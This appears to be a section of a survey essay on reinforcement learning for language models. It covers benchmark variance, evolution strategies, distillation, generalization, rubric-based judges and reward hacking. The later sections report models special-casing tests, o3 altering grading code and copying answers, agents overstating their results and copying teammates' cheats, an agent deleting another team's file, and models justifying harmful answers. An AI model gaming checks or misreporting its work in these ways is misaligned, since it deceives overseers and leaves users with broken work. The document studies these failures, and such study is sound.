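Scores usually vary less between runs than they would if every question were equally hard. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-weight model ten times on the 2024 AIME and found an average of 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. An improvement of one or two questions on a single run could therefore easily be luck.

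Larger models' scores vary as well. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that a 70-billion-weight model scored anywhere from 30% to 70% on repeated runs of the 2025 AIME, or 9 to 21 correct answers. Hardware also affects scores. When Hochlehnert's team ran one model on five computer clusters, its score varied by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which would cut the 8.4 points above to 2.6. Averaging fewer may not be enough. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one small model's average over eight answers per question on another contest still ranged from 20.4% to 27.1% depending on the seed.

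Henderson and colleagues retrained their system for every seed, while Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the seed only when testing finished models. Researchers can easily reduce variation in testing by asking each question more often. Measuring variation between training runs takes much more compute, and few teams repeat a large run. The best figure so far is Khatri and colleagues' margin of about 2 points, which is far better than three failures in ten but covers only one model and one training method.

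Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models under uniform conditions. Several teams had applied further RL to a small model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Most of the resulting models showed no clear improvement, including one family whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. DeepScaleR was an exception, scoring 37.0% on the 2024 AIME and 30.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the starting model. RL worked better on base models, raising one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, although Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of that model scored 82.9%.

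### Baselines that were too low

A paper can also exaggerate an improvement by underestimating the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on RL for language models against official scores and standardized tests. In most of them, the reported score of the starting model was well below what others had measured. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the correctly tested original. (Prabhu also worked on the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the two critiques are not fully independent.)

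This can happen without dishonesty. If a base model gets the right answer but does not put it in the expected box, a poorly designed test marks it wrong. RL then teaches the model to use the box, and its score rises although it has not become better at mathematics. Overly tight limits on answer length and unsuitable temperature settings have similar effects. *Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven papers, so some of the improvement it found from useless rewards may have been better formatting. Chandak and colleagues admit that their comparison is not always fair, because some official scores come from prompts with worked examples.

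In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that several well-known improvements shrank or disappeared when the models being compared had the same number of attempts and the same prompts. They also note that trained models are less likely to decline to answer. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 only 81, so comparing their scores partly measures how readily each model guesses. Tu and colleagues still conclude that RLVR works.

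A rising score during training can hide failures. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, repeated a published training run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and read what the model wrote. Researchers had celebrated "aha moments", when a model notices its own mistake, but the team also saw many "oops moments", when a model reaches the right answer, decides to check it and changes it to a wrong one. In one example, the model's check added a condition that did not belong in the problem, which led to a wrong answer. Counting words such as "wait" therefore does not show how well a model checks its work. The team also found that reasoning was more stable when the prompt asked for answers in the format the model knew from pretraining.

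These problems matter most for papers that claim a new algorithm is a few percentage points better than an old one. Henderson and colleagues had warned about such claims too. The problems do not cast doubt on the largest results. R1-Zero improved by 62 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, equivalent to almost 19 questions, and DeepSeek reported averages over many answers.

### Random changes to the weights

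If RL works mainly because of pretraining and a good verifier, a simpler method with the same advantages might do as well. There was already evidence for this in simulated robotics in 2018, when Mania, Guy and Recht trained simple linear policies by random search and needed no more samples than the best deep RL methods on standard walking and running tasks. They then tested their method with hundreds of random seeds and concluded that the usual evaluations were too optimistic, even for their own method.

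*Evolution strategies* are a related approach. The program makes N copies of a model, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and measures how much reward each copy earns. It then updates the original:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σᵢ zᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the random change to copy i, and zᵢ is how far that copy's reward was above or below average, in standard deviations. If copies with a slightly higher value of some weight tend to get higher rewards, that weight goes up. Evolution strategies explore by trying different weights, rather than by choosing different tokens as GRPO does. They also save a great deal of memory because they don't compute how each weight affected the answer.

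Most researchers assumed that this could not work for billions of weights. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed only 30 copies for models with up to 8 billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One solution is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.)

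| Model | Before training | Best RL result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for all their evolution strategies runs but had to search for good RL settings for each model. They also report that evolution strategies gave more consistent results across runs.

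Later work reduced this lead. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that much of the evidence came from a single dataset and that Qiu's team had not properly examined whether the models lost other abilities. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, reply that forgetting is not inevitable and that the earlier cases probably came from overfitting to small training sets. They trained four small models on mathematics with GRPO and with evolution strategies, using the same amount of computation for each. GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more, but evolution strategies did better when the models had 16 or 32 attempts. After training on the easier problems, GRPO models did worse than their starting models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

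Ba and colleagues also found that the improvement came from only a small share of the weight changes, the larger ones, and that larger models needed fewer copies. This may explain why 30 copies can be enough, since many different small adjustments to a pretrained model may work.

The old doubt about simpler rivals is therefore still partly justified, at least for models of up to 8 billion weights. RL's way of calculating updates may not be essential. But evolution strategies also train a model to earn more reward from a verifier, so their success doesn't count against training on reward. Models trained with either method can exploit a badly designed reward, although Qiu and colleagues saw this less often with evolution strategies.

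### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation from a stronger model is a more serious rival. DeepSeek compared it with RL on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% after being trained only to imitate solutions from R1.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar gap among models built on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math:

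| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Best of three RL-trained models on each test | 30.7% | 10.7% | 79.4% |
| Distillation from R1 | 52.3% | 39.0% | 94.1% |

The comparison gives distillation an advantage, because the distilled model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while the others could write only 4,096. The three RL-trained models also came from different teams, none of which had DeepSeek's resources.

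Distillation gives a denser training signal than a verifier, but it requires a stronger model to imitate, and R1 became one largely through RL. A company that distills R1 avoids most of the cost of RL because DeepSeek has already paid for that training.

Developers now often combine RL and distillation. Lambert describes how Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025. The company first made a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, programming or search, then trained a single model to imitate them all. That model matched the best specialist in every field but did not surpass it. For a small model, distillation is usually the better choice. The developer of the strongest model in a field has no better model to imitate, so it needs RL or some other way of learning from results to make further progress.

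## Generalization beyond the training tasks

Distillation beat RL on contest mathematics, the kind of problem the models were trained on, but Irpan's complaint about overfitting concerned performance outside the training conditions. Besides the laser-tag agents, he described an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained a program to play one side of a small mathematical game against a perfect opponent. The program played well against that opponent but worse against one that made mistakes.

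Image recognition had largely avoided this problem. A network trained on ImageNet learns to detect edges, textures and shapes, and these features are useful for almost any other image. Irpan wrote that deep RL had not yet had its "ImageNet for control" moment. OpenAI had tried to create one with Universe, a huge collection of games and web pages for agents to practice on, but he had heard that it was too difficult and led to little progress.

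### One model for many tasks

An Atari network was trained on images from one game, and the same joystick moves had different effects in other games, so little of what it learned from Pong could help it play Montezuma's Revenge. A language model reads and writes text in every task. RL on algebra changes the same weights the model uses to write programs, so a habit such as checking results can carry over to programming.

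People can also tell a language model what is new about a task, for example by putting a game's changed rules in the prompt. An Atari network had no input for rules, so it could adapt only through more training. Researchers can also run a simple test of generalization by changing an instruction in the prompt and seeing whether the model follows it or repeats what it did in training.

### Changing a rule after training

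Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used this test to compare RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In their card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the new values were given in the prompt. In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left".

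The team first fine-tuned an 11-billion-weight Llama model that can process images, so that it answered in a consistent format. They then continued with either more SFT or RL. They ran each task in two versions, one that described the scene in words and one that showed it as a picture. Under the changed rules, the models scored as follows:

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
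| Cards, in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct. Lambert concludes in his textbook that RL clearly learns rules that transfer, while SFT memorizes. The damage from SFT is striking, but RL's improvement at cards is modest, since the model still failed 85% of the hands.

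*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the collapse to training prompts that never varied. After thousands of examples in which a king counted as 10, the model kept counting it as 10 even when the prompt gave it a different value, so it could fail the test without having become worse at arithmetic. This explains the failure of SFT, but Chu and colleagues' RL runs also trained on a single rule and did not collapse in the same way.

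### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested a larger departure from the training task than a changed card value. It compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved as much in other areas. Models trained with RL transferred their gains better than models trained with SFT.

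Those models differed in many other ways, so the team also trained versions of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics questions. One version imitated correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. Another learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. The team then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medical questions), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions:

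| Average score | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. On programming, which neither version was trained on, RL raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6% and SFT lowered it to 21.9%.

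Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. RL reinforces answers that the model wrote itself, whereas SFT pulls it toward another model's text. On mathematics questions, they found that the network's internal activity shifted by 8.5 after RL and 19.2 after SFT. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) likewise found that RL kept more of a base model's internal features than SFT on identical data. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, Huan and colleagues measured almost equal shifts, 36.9 after RL and 38.2 after SFT. The scores differed most on those tasks, so the size of the shift doesn't explain the largest gap.

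Some of that gap probably comes from the form of the answers. One of the tests, HaluEval, asks whether a text contains made-up information. Guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, but the SFT model scored 2.3%, so it was probably not answering in a form that could be graded. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a similar failure in a Llama model trained on a single task. Three recipes that used only RL raised its performance on a wider set of tests above the base model's. Three that included SFT lowered it below the base model's, mainly because its answers to unfamiliar tasks had turned into gibberish.

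### Giving imitation a fairer trial

Two studies from 2026 argue that the earlier comparisons had stopped SFT too early or given it too little data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same base model as Huan and colleagues and saw the same weak transfer after one pass through about 20,000 correct mathematical solutions. When they continued for eight passes, scores in other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%.

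Those improvements of 17.6 and 19.2 points are larger than the 10.9 and 15.1 points that Huan and colleagues got from RL on the same two tests. The comparison is rough because the teams evaluated models differently and their programming scores for the base model differed by almost 8 points.

Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to the number puzzle Countdown. This raised its programming score to 43.8% and its science score to 53.0%, though the puzzle involves neither subject. The model probably learned general habits from the solutions, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach. Smaller models gained little and mostly copied the length of the solutions. The larger models, despite their gains, became more likely to answer harmful requests. Their written reasoning included justifications for answering, for instance that a request was for educational purposes.

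Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at the amount of data. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, which raised its average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per question matched RL at mathematics but fell short on the other tests. GRPO, however, had learned from eight attempts at each question. The team gave SFT more examples in stages:

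- About 39,000 correct solutions, as many as GRPO had seen, brought it close to RL on the other tests.
- Adding about 98,000 wrong solutions, to match all of GRPO's attempts, brought it level. The team suggests that many wrong solutions still contain useful steps.
- Taking 90% of the examples from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model put it ahead of RL.

Supervised fine-tuning can generalize as well as RL, but nine tenths of its best training data came from a model already trained with RL.

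Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, shows what happens without that help. He trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on a procedural counting task in two ways. One was GRPO. The other was SFT on the base model's own correct answers, drawn once before training. On new problems of the same kind, GRPO scored 77.8% and SFT 66.9%, even though he had picked the best of nine combinations of settings for SFT and tried only one for GRPO. With equal numbers of attempts on two other sets of questions, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points. Drawing fresh answers from the improving model three times closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap. (On harder problems, the GRPO models ran into the length limit too often for a fair comparison.)

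The two results are consistent if much of RL's advantage comes from the examples it generates. As the model improves, so do its attempts, and it learns from these better attempts in the next round of training. Another model trained to imitate them can then gain much of the same breadth.

Practice in mathematics helped with other subjects, which matters more for Irpan's doubt than which method wins. The size of that benefit is uncertain. On MMLU-Pro, one of Hou and colleagues' tests, the base model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. The test is multiple choice with up to ten options, so guessing would score around 10%. The base model surely knew some of the answers, so part of the improvement must have come from stating them in the expected form. Programming tests are stronger evidence, because a program has to work to pass.

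A pretrained starting point has also helped in robotics, where Irpan had worked. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model succeeded about 94% of the time after RL and 78% after SFT in familiar settings, and about 75% and 55% in unfamiliar ones. Both versions lost roughly 20 points, so RL improved the robot's performance in both settings but didn't make it much less sensitive to change.

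### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The closest modern match to the Atari complaint is the set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by playing what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. The games need no language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. In March 2026 the leading models scored under 1%.

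The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 135 games, of which 25 are public, and a game with L levels is scored like this when the player completes the first k:

score = min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ l , Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l · min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²) / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ l )

Here hₗ is the number of actions that a first-time human player needed on level l, and aₗ is the number the model needed. Later levels count for more. In a game with three levels, a model that finishes only the first two, in as many actions as the human, scores (1 + 2) / 6, or 50%. A model that finishes all three but takes twice as many actions as the human on each level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The test therefore penalizes the wasteful trial and error that Irpan had criticized in deep RL.

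A low score could still have causes other than poor generalization. *DiG-bench* (2026) also reports a test on text versions of five of the public games, which replace the grids with short strings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level in a median of 24 steps, compared with 23 for people. The text versions could not reproduce all of the spatial logic, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in reading the pictures.

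Memory was another obstacle. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long. This tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level on the standard setup.

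The next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserves its reasoning, as ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. The organizers had not published the games used in these tests. On 96% of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores on the standard setup had therefore risen from under 1% to 70.3%, and preserving the model's reasoning added the last 30 points.

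ARC Prize also reported that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. In one game, its notes recorded the level, the position of a hub and the lengths of the moving parts. On the standard setup, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions.

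DQN learned each game by changing its weights over millions of frames. Astra works out a new game within a single attempt through written reasoning, without changing its weights, so the old complaint about generalization no longer holds for games like these.

RL's contribution to this is hard to determine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits work on pretraining, RL and alignment together. Developers can also train a model on the 25 public games, or on others like them, so the model may be familiar with the type of game even if the test's games are new to it. Irpan had expected training on a wide range of environments to help in this way. Smaller systems have made progress too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the associated contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline.

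### Work that no program can check

An ARC-AGI-3 game has clear rules, and the computer can detect when a level is finished. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, called GPT-6 Astra's result impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expected the model to do best where answers are verifiable and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

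The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in a 2025 paper of that name, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to a table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same table gives GPT-6 Astra about 21%, although OpenAI reports that this model solved 98% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems with checkable answers.

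Progress on open-ended work has therefore been fast, but it started later than progress on verifiable tasks and is still far behind. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. GPT-6 Astra's scores on mathematics and freelance projects illustrate this gap, though freelance projects also differ from mathematics in their length and in the software they require.

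Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) suggests that a checkable result is not always enough. Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, and each experiment measured how well an idea worked. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, and even they did not fully solve the task. The task had a usable reward but did not meet Irpan's conditions of cheap experience and good priors, because each test was expensive and the models lacked a good enough idea.

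In most office work, by contrast, a model can easily make many attempts, but no program can score them. Developers try to extend RL to such work by using an *AI judge*, a language model that checks each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that particular task. Suppose the task is to explain why a city's buses have lost passengers. The rubric might give 3 points for yearly passenger numbers, 3 for considering fares and service cuts, 2 for separating causes from coincidences, and 2 for estimating the cost of any proposals. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the 10 points the report earns.

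The rest of the training can stay the same. If four reports score 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, GRPO assigns an advantage of −1.41 to the worst, +1.41 to the best and 0 to the other two, which therefore provide no learning signal. Judging is easier than it would be with a single grade for the whole report, and a partly successful report still receives some reward.

A judge can more easily check that a report contains a cost estimate than that the estimate is sound, so training may reward reports that only look complete. Models also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Whoever writes the rubric must know beforehand what a good answer contains, which is possible for a report on buses but not for a discovery.

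Public scores do not show how much rubrics have helped. Developers may change the base model, the RL training and the harness between releases, and the Remote Labor Index measures only the finished system.

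## What verifiers fixed about reward functions, and what models still exploit

A rubric rewards only what its author thought to write down. Irpan had made much the same complaint about reward functions in general, writing that a reward must capture exactly what the designer wants because RL reinforces whatever earns it, intended or not. A reward that differs from the designer's aim is *misspecified*.

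He passed on a story from a talk about a simulated robot hand that had to hammer in a nail. The researcher first rewarded the hand for how far the nail went in, and it punched the nail without using the hammer. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

### The boat race

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described the best-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course and earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race, so they used the score as the reward.

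The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Suppose, for illustration, that a boat finishes the course in two minutes and hits 40 targets worth 10 points each, for 400 points. If a lap of the lagoon takes six seconds and hits three targets, two minutes of circling earns 600. Circling was therefore the best policy for the reward the designers had chosen.

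The points in CoastRunners were a shaped reward. DeepMind (2020) notes that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are *potential-based*. A potential-based reward assigns every position a value, such as the distance covered along the course, and awards points for changes in that value. The agent gains points by going forward and loses them by going back, so a full circle earns nothing (leaving aside any discount for later rewards), whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap.

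An OpenAI post suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. Language model developers later adopted versions of the first two, as supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The post also warned that a learned reward could be high in states that match no sensible goal.

Irpan found the post slightly annoying because its point seemed obvious to him. He also thought the problem it described was rare. "Reward hacking is the exception", he wrote, and poor habits such as running upside down were much more common. Both problems depend on exploration. To exploit a reward, an agent has to find a behavior that scores higher than the intended one, and agents that started from random weights often failed to find even the intended one. A pretrained model explores much better, so it is also more likely to find loopholes.

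### What a known answer fixes

A reward model can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures, and the models trained on it learned to mention these creatures. OpenAI then used some of those models' answers to train other models, which spread the habit.

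A language model cannot exploit a program that checks whether its answer is 77. The model can only write text, it cannot access the verifier, and it earns the reward only if its text ends in 77. It can still guess, but rarely succeeds. DeepSeek could therefore rely on verifiers throughout R1-Zero's training, whereas it used reward models only briefly for R1.

Pretraining had also made sparse rewards workable, so designers did not have to reward signs of progress, the practice that had gone wrong in the boat race. For mathematics with known answers, developers now have a reward that is learnable and close to what they want, so RLVR meets Irpan's condition of a clean reward in this narrow domain.

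### Right answers without useful reasoning

However, the verifier ignores the model's written reasoning, so the reward does not require it to be sound or even relevant. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on the reasoning they write. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties before and after training.

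One is how much the reasoning affects the answer. The team cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once:

CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and pₖ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after the first k tokens. JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If a model assigns its final answer a probability of 95% before reasoning and 96% at the end, its CIR is close to 0.

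The other property is whether the reasoning is sufficient for someone else to reach an answer. The team deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without. If the model gave the same answer both times, the team counted the reasoning as sufficient.

In a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, accuracy rose, but the reasoning became less important on 19 of the 40 tasks and less sufficient on 17. On a matrix puzzle, for example, the model gave more correct answers while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

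The model probably did not need the reasoning for many of these puzzles, since a version trained to answer directly did about as well where both measures ended up low. Contest mathematics is different, because few models could solve an AIME problem without any working. The study is weak evidence that reasoning models in general don't use their own reasoning, but it shows that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee reasoning that people can check. Yu and colleagues improved both measures by first fine-tuning the model on a few good solutions or by adding the measures to the reward, and the second method did not reduce accuracy.

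### Tests as a sample of correct behavior

A mathematics problem has one answer to check, but a program must work on many inputs, and its tests cover only some of them. Suppose a model has to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. The correct rule is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The verifier tests 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2100 (no), and the model can see these tests, as coding agents often can. Three different programs pass:

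| Program | Reward from the three tests | Correct on 1996, 2000, 2001 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the full rule | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Accepts years divisible by 4 unless they end in 00 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Answers yes for 2024 and no for everything else | 1 | 1 of 4 |

The last program *special-cases* the tests, meaning it checks for the tested inputs instead of solving the problem. The middle one is a real attempt at the problem that contains a mistake. GRPO makes all three more likely by the same amount.

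How quickly special-casing spreads depends on how hard the honest solution is. Say that a model special-cases on 5% of its attempts, which always passes, and works honestly on the rest. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are:

| Task | Honest attempts that pass | Share of passing programs that are special-cased | Average advantage of honest work | Average advantage of special-casing |
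|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 6% | −0.03 | +0.48 |
| Hard | 2% | 72% | −0.19 | +3.67 |

Training favors the shortcut in both cases, but far more strongly on the hard task. Wen and colleagues argued that rewards improve reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, but here flawed reasoning succeeds more often.

None of this happens unless the model first tries the shortcut. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce reward hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of flawed verifier. Unless prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 models trained with RL learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all. Many of the apparent hacks, like the middle program above, were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that weak tests had missed.

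Larger programs have more behavior that tests don't cover. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, but hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one might join them, group the results and filter the groups.

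The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in project size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. A program whose features work separately but not together may just be unfinished. That would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps. Hidden tests can also miss cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that such tests added little to what a language model detected by reading the code, at least on short programming problems where the cheating was unambiguous.

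### How often models cheat

An agent with access to files may also be able to reach the grader itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports many such cases. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes copied an answer the scoring program had already computed, or altered the code that checked its work. (A model earns no reward during a test, but METR takes cheating there as a sign of what training had rewarded.)

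How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the tasks. On a broad set of software tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and o3 cheated in every run of one task. The RE-Bench tasks were harder, and the model could read their scoring code.

Unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 could identify what the user wanted. After o3 planned one of these exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Asking it not to cheat made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when METR asked for only the methods the designer intended. With so few runs, the higher figure could be due to chance. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a comparable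 way on its tasks, although people were paid for high scores.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether RL makes models take shortcuts by comparing two models that DeepSeek built on the same base model. On identical tasks that offered shortcuts, DeepSeek-V3 took one in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The comparison does not isolate RL, because V3 also had some RL and R1-Zero had no training in how to behave as an assistant. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training combined RL with other methods, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. RL on verifiable tasks can therefore make cheating more common, but the rest of the training can offset this.

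Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined tests in which models search a simulated computer system for a hidden code. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of its 475, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

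By December 2026 the best models had much lower rates on at least one test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a security startup, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that it uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

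| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates aren't comparable with METR's or AISI's, because the tasks and definitions differ. Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary to reach a goal, as when an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The spread among Google's models suggests that a developer can change the rate a great deal between models.

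A low rate of reward hacking for one agent may not hold for a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. After learning that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated without having seen another agent do so. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

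### Better tests or a growing problem

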